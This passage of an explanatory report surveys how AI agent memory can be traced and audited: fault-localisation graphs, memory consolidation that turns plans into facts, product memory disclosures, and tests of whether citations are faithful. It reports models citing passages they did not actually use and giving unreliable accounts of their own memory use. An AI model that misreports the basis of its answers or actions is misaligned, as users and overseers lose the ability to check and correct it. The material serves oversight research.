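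*MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) records the whole history of a memory system as a graph. Each node is either a piece of data, such as a message, memory or prompt, or an operation, such as extracting a fact, updating a memory or running a search. Edges connect each operation to the data it read and the data it produced. To build the graph, developers add recording statements to the memory system's code.

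The goal is to find the earliest decisive faulty operation. An operation qualifies if it was faulty, everything upstream was correct, and the final answer would have been right if its output had been correct and every later step had worked perfectly. If several operations qualify, the earliest one counts. In the example, the update qualifies, but the operation that first stored the rule does not, because it worked correctly.

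MemTrace searches for this operation in stages:

1. It combines the question with the correct answer and uses keyword and embedding search to find the original messages that matter.
2. It puts these messages on a list, along with the question, and always takes the earliest item on the list next.
3. A language model examines the operations that involve this item. If they look correct, it adds their relevant outputs to the list.
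4. The search ends when the model finds the fault or runs out of steps.

For M2, the search would begin at the message that announced the 50-euro limit, pass the operation that stored it and stop at the update. The model only judges whether an operation was decisive. Deng and colleagues don't test that judgment by replaying the system with a corrected output, because rerunning all the later steps would take too much computation and those steps could fail for other reasons.

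They tested the method on 160 failures from four memory systems, for which five members of their own team had identified the faulty operation and the type of error. They compared it with a model that reads the log all at once and with a variant that searches the log by text pattern. These are the results with GPT-5.4, as percentages:

| Method | Correct error type | Correct operation | Correct operation, Mem0 only | Correct operation, EverMemOS only |
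|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 51.9 | 18.8 | 5.0 | 17.5 |
| Text search | 53.8 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 35.0 |
| Following the graph | 54.4 | 38.1 | 59.2 | 7.5 |

Following the graph worked best on Mem0, whose failures more often began when it extracted or updated memories. Text search did much better on EverMemOS, where most failures began during retrieval or answering. Even the better method identified the wrong operation in more than half of all cases, so its answer only gives a developer a place to start looking.

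Provenance records would make the search easier. When Deng and colleagues supplied the source passages for three of the systems, the share of correctly identified operations rose from 44.2% to 54.2%. Adding a short description of how each memory system works raised it to 58.3%. Without this help, following the graph used about 1.9 million tokens per failure across all four systems and took about four minutes.

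The diagnoses were accurate enough to help with repairs. Deng and colleagues let a program rewrite only the prompts involved in each faulty operation of Mem0. After three rounds, Mem0's score on LoCoMo rose from 59.08% to 66.70%. Rewriting without the diagnosis lowered it to 44.73%. The diagnostic report on Mem0 also identified updates that left a memory's content unchanged but gave it a new date. An overseer who saw only the current memory could not notice this.

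The method needs a correct answer for comparison. In the refund case, the manager would have to specify one, for example that the agent should have located the parcel and paid nothing. Deng and colleagues focus on failures with a single origin. If M1 and M5 contain the same mistake because a model misread two separate conversations, correcting one leaves the other in the store.

### Memories that combine scattered evidence

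A record with one source passage works well for a memory that came from one place, but many memories combine things that people said weeks apart. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 memories that models had written from long conversations, half from LoCoMo and half from the HaluMem-Medium benchmark. The models had cited passages to support each memory, but those citations were insufficient for 42.5% of the LoCoMo memories and 51.0% of the HaluMem-Medium memories.

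When Liu and Zhao used BM25 to add up to 12 passages from earlier in the history, about 60% of the memories that had looked unsupported turned out to be supported. An overseer who relied only on the citations would have wrongly rejected these memories. Around a fifth of all the memories still lacked support after this search, though some of the missing evidence may be in passages that BM25 didn't find.

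Liu and Zhao count a memory as supported only if the evidence supports every part of its meaning. If $\mathcal{O}(m)$ is the set of facts, relations and qualifications in memory $m$, and $E$ is the evidence, then

$$Y(m,E)=1 \quad\text{if } E \text{ supports every } o\in\mathcal{O}(m),\ \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

"The user moved to Boston because of the new job" therefore requires evidence of the move, the job and the causal connection between them. In one real case, a woman's history included her hope of establishing a sports academy and, separately, the fact that her friends and contacts were supportive. In the stored memory, she was already building the academy with their support. Each part has a source, so a provenance record could link to both passages and look complete. M1 has a similar gap if the refund and the five stars both appear in the conversation but nothing there connects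 them.

Automatic checks do not reliably catch such errors. Liu and Zhao used three language models to choose which of 391 memories to store. Depending on the model and the type of check, the models accepted between 59% and 90% of the 78 memories that lacked support or contradicted the history. Showing the models more of the history helped them keep valid memories with incomplete citations, but two of the three then accepted more unsupported memories.

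In a controlled test, Liu and Zhao wrote false memories whose details appeared plausibly in different passages. The models accepted between 65% and 88% of these memories, but only between 0% and 10% when the passages were replaced with irrelevant ones. The models apparently treated the presence of the details as evidence that they were connected.

Asking for more detailed checks made some models reject valid memories. When Liu and Zhao had the models verify four additional true details about valid memories, Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's barely changed. A developer who adds checks to keep out false memories may therefore lose many true ones, depending on the model. The study's reference labels came mainly from language models, although human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample.

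WikiTrace derives each lesson from a single run, so the evidence for a lesson is all in one place and the lesson is easier to trace. But it can't store a pattern that only becomes visible across several runs, and its store may fill up with duplicates.

### Correcting a note against the session log

On 6 November 2026, Anthropic published a study in which its model Claude revised its own notes between sessions. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* describes the central example, from the video game Pokémon Red. The player has to cross a cave system called Mt. Moon from west to east. Claude used the Pokémon Center, a building near the western entrance, as a landmark, but had noted that it was on the eastern side. Whenever Claude left the building, it acted as if it had already crossed the mountain.

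With the wrong note, the agent fell from the same ledge three times, walked back to the previous town and never reached Cerulean City on the far side. Anthropic then had the model compare the same folder of notes with the word-for-word log of the session, and the model found and corrected the error. The agent then went straight back into the cave and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps.

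The comparison resembles an ablation because both attempts started from the same folder, but it covers one error in one game, an example Anthropic chose to present. The error was also easy to confirm, since a game log can show where a building stands. The log of the refund conversation may never show why the customer left five stars.

Thomas gives a similar caution in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* about another comparison in the study. Over about 10,000 steps, the older model Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 files of notes and won one badge, while Fable 5 kept ten files and won four. Each figure comes from a single run. Whatever the reason for the difference in badges, a person can check ten files much more easily than 413.

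Anthropic also tested a case in which the model rewrote a large body of sources. In 128 sessions, agents turned about 350,000 internal documents from a software company into a wiki. Qubit reports how much of the marking scheme for 25 questions the model could then satisfy:

| What the model could use | Share of the marking criteria met |
|---|---|
| The finished wiki | 48% |
| Search of the documents | 53% |
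| Both | 61% |

The wiki helped most when the model could also search, and on its own it was slightly worse than search. The test was small, but it supports keeping the original documents after a model has summarised them.

### What merging and rewriting remove

Anthropic sells developers a similar process called "dreaming", a feature of Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) dates the feature's launch to 6 May. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes dreaming as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and memory stores, looks for patterns and curates the memories.

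Third-party accounts describe the records it leaves in more detail. gu-log's *Claude Needs Sleep Now* (2026), which relays a tweet, reports that the process reads up to 100 sessions and writes a new store without editing the original. agentic-ai's guide *Claude Managed Agents* advises developers to review the new store before attaching it to later sessions. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on an Anthropic talk, the service keeps a version history that records which agent made each change, when, and in which session. In the demonstration, the process merged five redundant entries into one, removed an outdated entry, and marked others as verified against a transcript.

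If these accounts are right, an overseer can compare the stores before and after a revision and find the session in which a memory changed. The version history could show that an agent rewrote M1 on 2 May, but the manager would still need a source link to the original conversation to judge whether the new wording is true. The verification marks can also be wrong, because a model that checks memories can make the mistakes that Liu and Zhao found.

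Suppose the process merges M1 and M5 into "Customers rate refunds for late deliveries highly". The new memory looks like a general rule, but it is based on one case if M1 and M5 summarise the same conversation, and only two if they summarise different ones. The merged text doesn't show which is true, and it omits whatever made each refund appropriate. To preserve that information, the process would have to copy both source links to the new memory and keep the two originals.

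Older evidence about influence also doesn't apply directly to the merged memory. The retrieval log records successes and failures for M1 and M5, and any earlier reruns removed one or the other. If one of the customers later asks the company to delete her data, the developer can't cut her part out of the merged sentence and has to rewrite it from the remaining source.

Repeated rewriting can change a memory's meaning even when no single edit looks serious. Liu and Zhao followed memories through several rounds of consolidation and checked whether the rewriting had changed the time given for an event or turned a plan or possibility into a fact.

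| Model that rewrote the memories | Wrong time, at first and after four rounds | Wrong status, at first and after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 8.4% → 69.7% | 15.8% → 78.1% |
| Qwen | 7.0% → 91.1% | 12.0% → 92.6% |

Liu and Zhao caution that the rounds also differed in which memories they contained and how many passages those memories cited, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase. Still, changes from rewriting would matter for the refund agent. "The operator considered a refund" could become "the operator approved a refund" through a series of small changes.

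A developer can reduce the risk by rewriting each memory from the original conversation instead of from its latest summary. This takes more computation. Qubit reports that Anthropic's researchers recommend rechecking notes more often if they go out of date easily or the model uses them heavily. The company must also keep the conversations for as long as it keeps the memories, which may conflict with its promises to customers about how long it stores their data.

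## What users and overseers are shown

The manager can follow M1 back to the original conversation only if her software gives her the link. A developer may record much more than its product displays. The product can show a list of stored memories, a log of retrieved memories, citations in the answer, or a model-generated explanation of which memories were used.

### Four kinds of disclosure

| Display | Why did the system retrieve the memory? | Did the memory change the output? | Where did the memory come from? |
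|---|---|---|---|
| List of stored memories | No answer | No answer | Answered only if entries link to their sources |
| Retrieval log | Answered if it includes the query, scores and settings | No answer, but it identifies the memories to remove in a rerun | Answered only if entries link to their sources |
| Citations in the answer | No answer | No reliable answer | The link leads to the cited item, which may itself be a summary |
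| The model's own account | A claim to check against the log | A claim to check with reruns | A claim to check against the source |

With a list of stored memories, the manager could find M5, which contains the same lesson as M1, and delete both. But the list wouldn't show her which memories the agent had read before it issued the refund. For that she would need the log, which would include M1, M4 and M5 but not M2, the supervisor rule.

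Citations are less useful for actions than for answers because they attach to sentences, and an action such as a refund is a tool call. The agent could correctly cite M4 for the sentence "Parcels in the north are running late" and issue the refund in the same turn without citing anything for it.

### Memory sources in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced "memory sources" for ChatGPT on 5 May 2026. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) describes the feature as showing users "some of the context" behind a personalised answer. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a Sources entry may appear below a response that used personal context. It can list past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected emails.

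Depending on the source, a user may be able to correct or delete a saved memory, delete a past chat, open a file or email, or mark a source as relevant or not relevant. Sources do not appear in a conversation opened through a shared link, so an outside reviewer with only the link can't check them.

OpenAI warns on a help page that Sources may not show every factor that shaped a response. It also says there that ChatGPT can use remembered details to write a web search query, for example by adding a dietary preference to a search for restaurants. The preference would then affect which restaurants the model reads about, but OpenAI does not say whether Sources would list it.

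OpenAI does not explain how ChatGPT decides that an item contributed to a response. The list is a partial retrieval log if software lists items it placed in the context. If the model chooses the items instead, the list is closer to a set of citations and deserves less trust.

ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so deleting one leaves the other. To remove a fact completely, a user has to delete both the saved memory and the chat where she first mentioned it, then check the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. She can also select "Don't mention this again", which reduces future references to the information but doesn't delete its source. If the information still affected responses, the reduced references would make that harder for her to notice.

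The memory summary is also incomplete. OpenAI says this high-level view may omit less relevant details and information from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. An older version of the feature, still available to some users, keeps a list of separate memories instead. These are easier to test because a user can change one and leave the rest alone.

### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic changed the memory of its assistant Claude on 25 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). Users can now see, topic by topic, what Claude remembers. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the topics as short files that users can read, edit or delete. This comes close to DeChant's principle that users should control an agent's memories.

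Claude shows more about its searches of past chats than about its use of memory files. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that a search appears in the conversation as a tool call, and that citations link to the original chats. It describes no similar display for memory files. A user who gets an answer based on an outdated file may have to guess which one to correct.

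Deleting a chat does not delete the memories that Claude derived from it, so a user can still have a saved memory but not the conversation she would need to check it. In the older version of the memory feature, which some Enterprise customers still have, Claude removed deleted conversations from its memory summary within 24 hours.

The owner of a Team or Enterprise account can't view or edit a member's individual memories in the product, although data exports include them. Anthropic does not log members' edits to their memories, so a manager investigating an incident could find a memory in an export but could not tell from the audit log whether the employee had changed it since the incident.

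Google's Gemini assistant shows users a Memory summary, which Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* describes as a bulleted list sorted into categories. Users can rewrite or delete any line, and Gemini keeps a dated history of the changes. India TV News' *Google Gemini gets new Memory Summary tool* reports that Google first offered the summary in English to adults in the United States with a paid AI plan.

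Removing a line from the summary does not delete the chat it came from. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) tells users to delete a past chat if they want Gemini to stop using it for personalisation. Changes in a connected app, such as deleting an email, may take days to affect Gemini's responses.

Gemini can also place the label "Your saved info" among the sources below a response. Google's help page *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, which uses an older name for the setting, warns that the label may sometimes appear by mistake. OpenAI's warning is instead about influences missing from its list.

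| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| View of stored memories | A summary, or separate items in the older version | Separate topics | A summary sorted into categories |
| Display with a response | Sources, which may be incomplete | Searches of past chats and links to them | A label for saved information, which may be wrong |
| Effect of deleting a chat | Separate saved memories remain | Memories derived from it remain | Gemini stops using that chat for personalisation |
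| History of changes | Version history for saved memories on some plans | No log of members' edits in company accounts | Dated history of changes to the summary |

### Correct citations can be unfaithful

A citation is correct if the source supports the statement. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the source also had a causal effect on the statement. A model may answer from its weights and then look for a source that agrees, which they call post-rationalisation.

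In one example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that states this. The answer and the citation look the same whether the model read the fact in the document or already knew it. Checking whether the document supports the answer therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

Whether an agent actually used the memory it cites matters when someone tries to correct it. Suppose an agent answers a question about a carrier's public compensation rules from its weights but cites a memory that contains the same rules. If the rules change and a manager updates the memory, the agent may keep giving the old answer. Private facts are less likely to be in the weights, but the agent may still have taken one from the current conversation or from a memory it didn't cite.

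Some systems write an answer first and then search for sources to support it. Wallat and colleagues regard such citations as unfaithful by design, because they do not reflect how the model reached its answer. When a model writes citations along with its answer, they may be faithful, but nothing guarantees it.

The experiment used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from sources. The model received questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real user queries, with five Wikipedia passages for each. Cohere's prompt had the model write an answer without citations and then a version with them.

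Wallat and colleagues took short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of other passages, and asked the same questions again. They treated a citation to an altered passage as a sign of post-rationalisation, because the added phrase had no factual context.

| Passage that received the phrase | Questions | Share of altered passages cited |
|---|---|---|
| Random passage | 1,344 | 12% |
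| Passage judged relevant but not cited before | 702 | 57% |
| Passage cited before for something else | 829 | 55% |

The model repeated the original statement in 63% to 70% of cases. The 12% is 116 citations among the 936 cases with a random passage in which the model repeated the original statement.

The paper concludes that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which is more than the test establishes. The 57% is the share of altered passages that attracted a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that were unfaithful. The passage the model originally cited was still in the context, so the model could have taken the answer from there and then added a second citation because the phrase matched. That citation would be poor, but the answer would not have come from the weights. A relevant passage about penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin" might also look like real support.

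Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text does not change how the model finds its answer. They also tested only one model, Command R+, which is now old. Their result is good evidence that Command R+ sometimes cited passages because words matched, but it is a weak estimate of how often current models post-rationalise.

### Newer tests of citations

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) repeats the planting test and adds a control. It also compares three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they were trained from. The agents' developers reported answer quality but not how many citations were faithful. They rewarded correct final answers, so an agent earned the same reward whether it read the answer in a source or already knew it.

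*Cited but Unused* (2026) tests more directly whether an answer came from the weights. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find a value, such as a date, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages.
2. Replace it with a false value throughout the passages, including their titles.
3. Have the model answer again.
4. Classify the answer as coming from the context if it contains the new value, or from the weights if it contains the old one.

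The test discards answers that contain both values or neither. It also excludes questions that mention the value, because the model could copy it from the question.

For the refund agent, a developer could change the limit in M2 from 50 to 80 euros and ask when a refund needs a supervisor. An answer of 80 would show that the agent used the context. If the answer is 50, the model may not have used M2, or it may have kept the old limit because the new one conflicted with something else in the context. Replacing the value everywhere would not show which passage the model used. To test a citation to one memory, the developer would have to change that memory alone, but a second memory with the old value could then hide its influence.

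*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) studies how a model generates citations internally. It describes the causal influence of cited documents as a critical but unverified assumption.

### Models' accounts of their own memory use

Some products also rely on the model to explain itself. Google says that Gemini will try to reference or explain the information it used from connected sources, and that if it doesn't, users can ask. The reply is a new output, which the model may base on what would make a good explanation.

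Even a request to list memories can produce errors. *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a 2025 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, reports that when ChatGPT was asked to reproduce its hidden context, the list of saved memories it printed sometimes included items from other sections of the context. A user who trusted the list would look for these items among her saved memories and not find them. This is an informal observation of an older version, but it shows why the software's own record is better evidence of what the context contained.

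The manager can't use the software's record to confirm an explanation of the agent's action, such as the claim that it paid the refund because of the carrier delays in M4. To check that, the manager has to rerun the agent without M4.

### How to test a source list

Ablation can also test a list such as ChatGPT's Sources. The tester needs to change both the memories the list includes and those it leaves out, because testing only the listed ones can reveal false entries but not missing ones.

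| | Changing the memory alters the response | Changing the memory makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Listed memory | The entry is right | The entry is false, or another memory has the same effect |
| Unlisted memory | The list is incomplete | The omission is right, or another memory has the same effect |

Testers need a large sample of unlisted memories because there are so many of them that even a low rate of influence adds up. Suppose a typical response lists three memories and leaves out 50. Changing a listed memory alters the response 60% of the time, and changing an unlisted one alters it 2% of the time. The average response has 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 influential memories on the list and 50 × 0.02 = 1 missing from it. The list would omit about 36% of the influential memories, even though 98% of the memories it leaves out had no effect. The tester also has to rerun some responses without changing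 anything, because chance variation between runs could easily produce a 2% rate.

Redundant memories such as M1 and M5 complicate the test. If the list includes only M1, removing one memory at a time could make it seem that M1 was listed by mistake and that M5 was correctly left out.

Altering a memory often gives a clearer result than removing it. If the tester changes M3 from "Customer prefers email" to "Customer prefers phone" and the agent offers to call, the tester can see M3's influence in the response.

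A product's developer can do all this with saved contexts, but users have cruder tools. If a user deletes a saved memory from ChatGPT, the same fact may remain in an old chat, and the deletion can take time to have an effect. She can also ask her question in an unpersonalised temporary chat, which uses no existing memories. But this also removes her custom instructions and plugins, so a different answer shows only that something in her settings or history mattered. Similarly, pausing Claude's memory switches off all topics at once.

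### Whether people find the wrong memory

The help pages from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google explain how to correct a memory but cite no user studies on whether people notice when a memory needs correcting. Wallat and colleagues call for more research on how attribution affects users' trust.

The available evidence about use is anecdotal. In TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary*, a reporter checked his summary for errors and found that Gemini had confused some of his interests with experiments he had run on it. He could recognise the mistake because he knew his own interests. The manager would have a harder time with M1, which reads like an ordinary success story about someone else's case.

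A useful study would plant one outdated memory in each participant's store and show the participant a response it had affected. Some participants would see only the list of stored memories, and others would also see a source list. The researchers would count how many people corrected the planted memory and how many deleted a valid one by mistake. In some trials, the source list should omit the planted memory to test whether people stop searching after checking every listed source.

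### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Companies that provide or deploy these systems must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety legislation. An ordinary refund agent would probably fall into neither group.

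The logging duty does not require companies to attribute outputs to particular memories. A provider could still record the retrieved memories with each tool call, which would give an overseer the material for a rerun.
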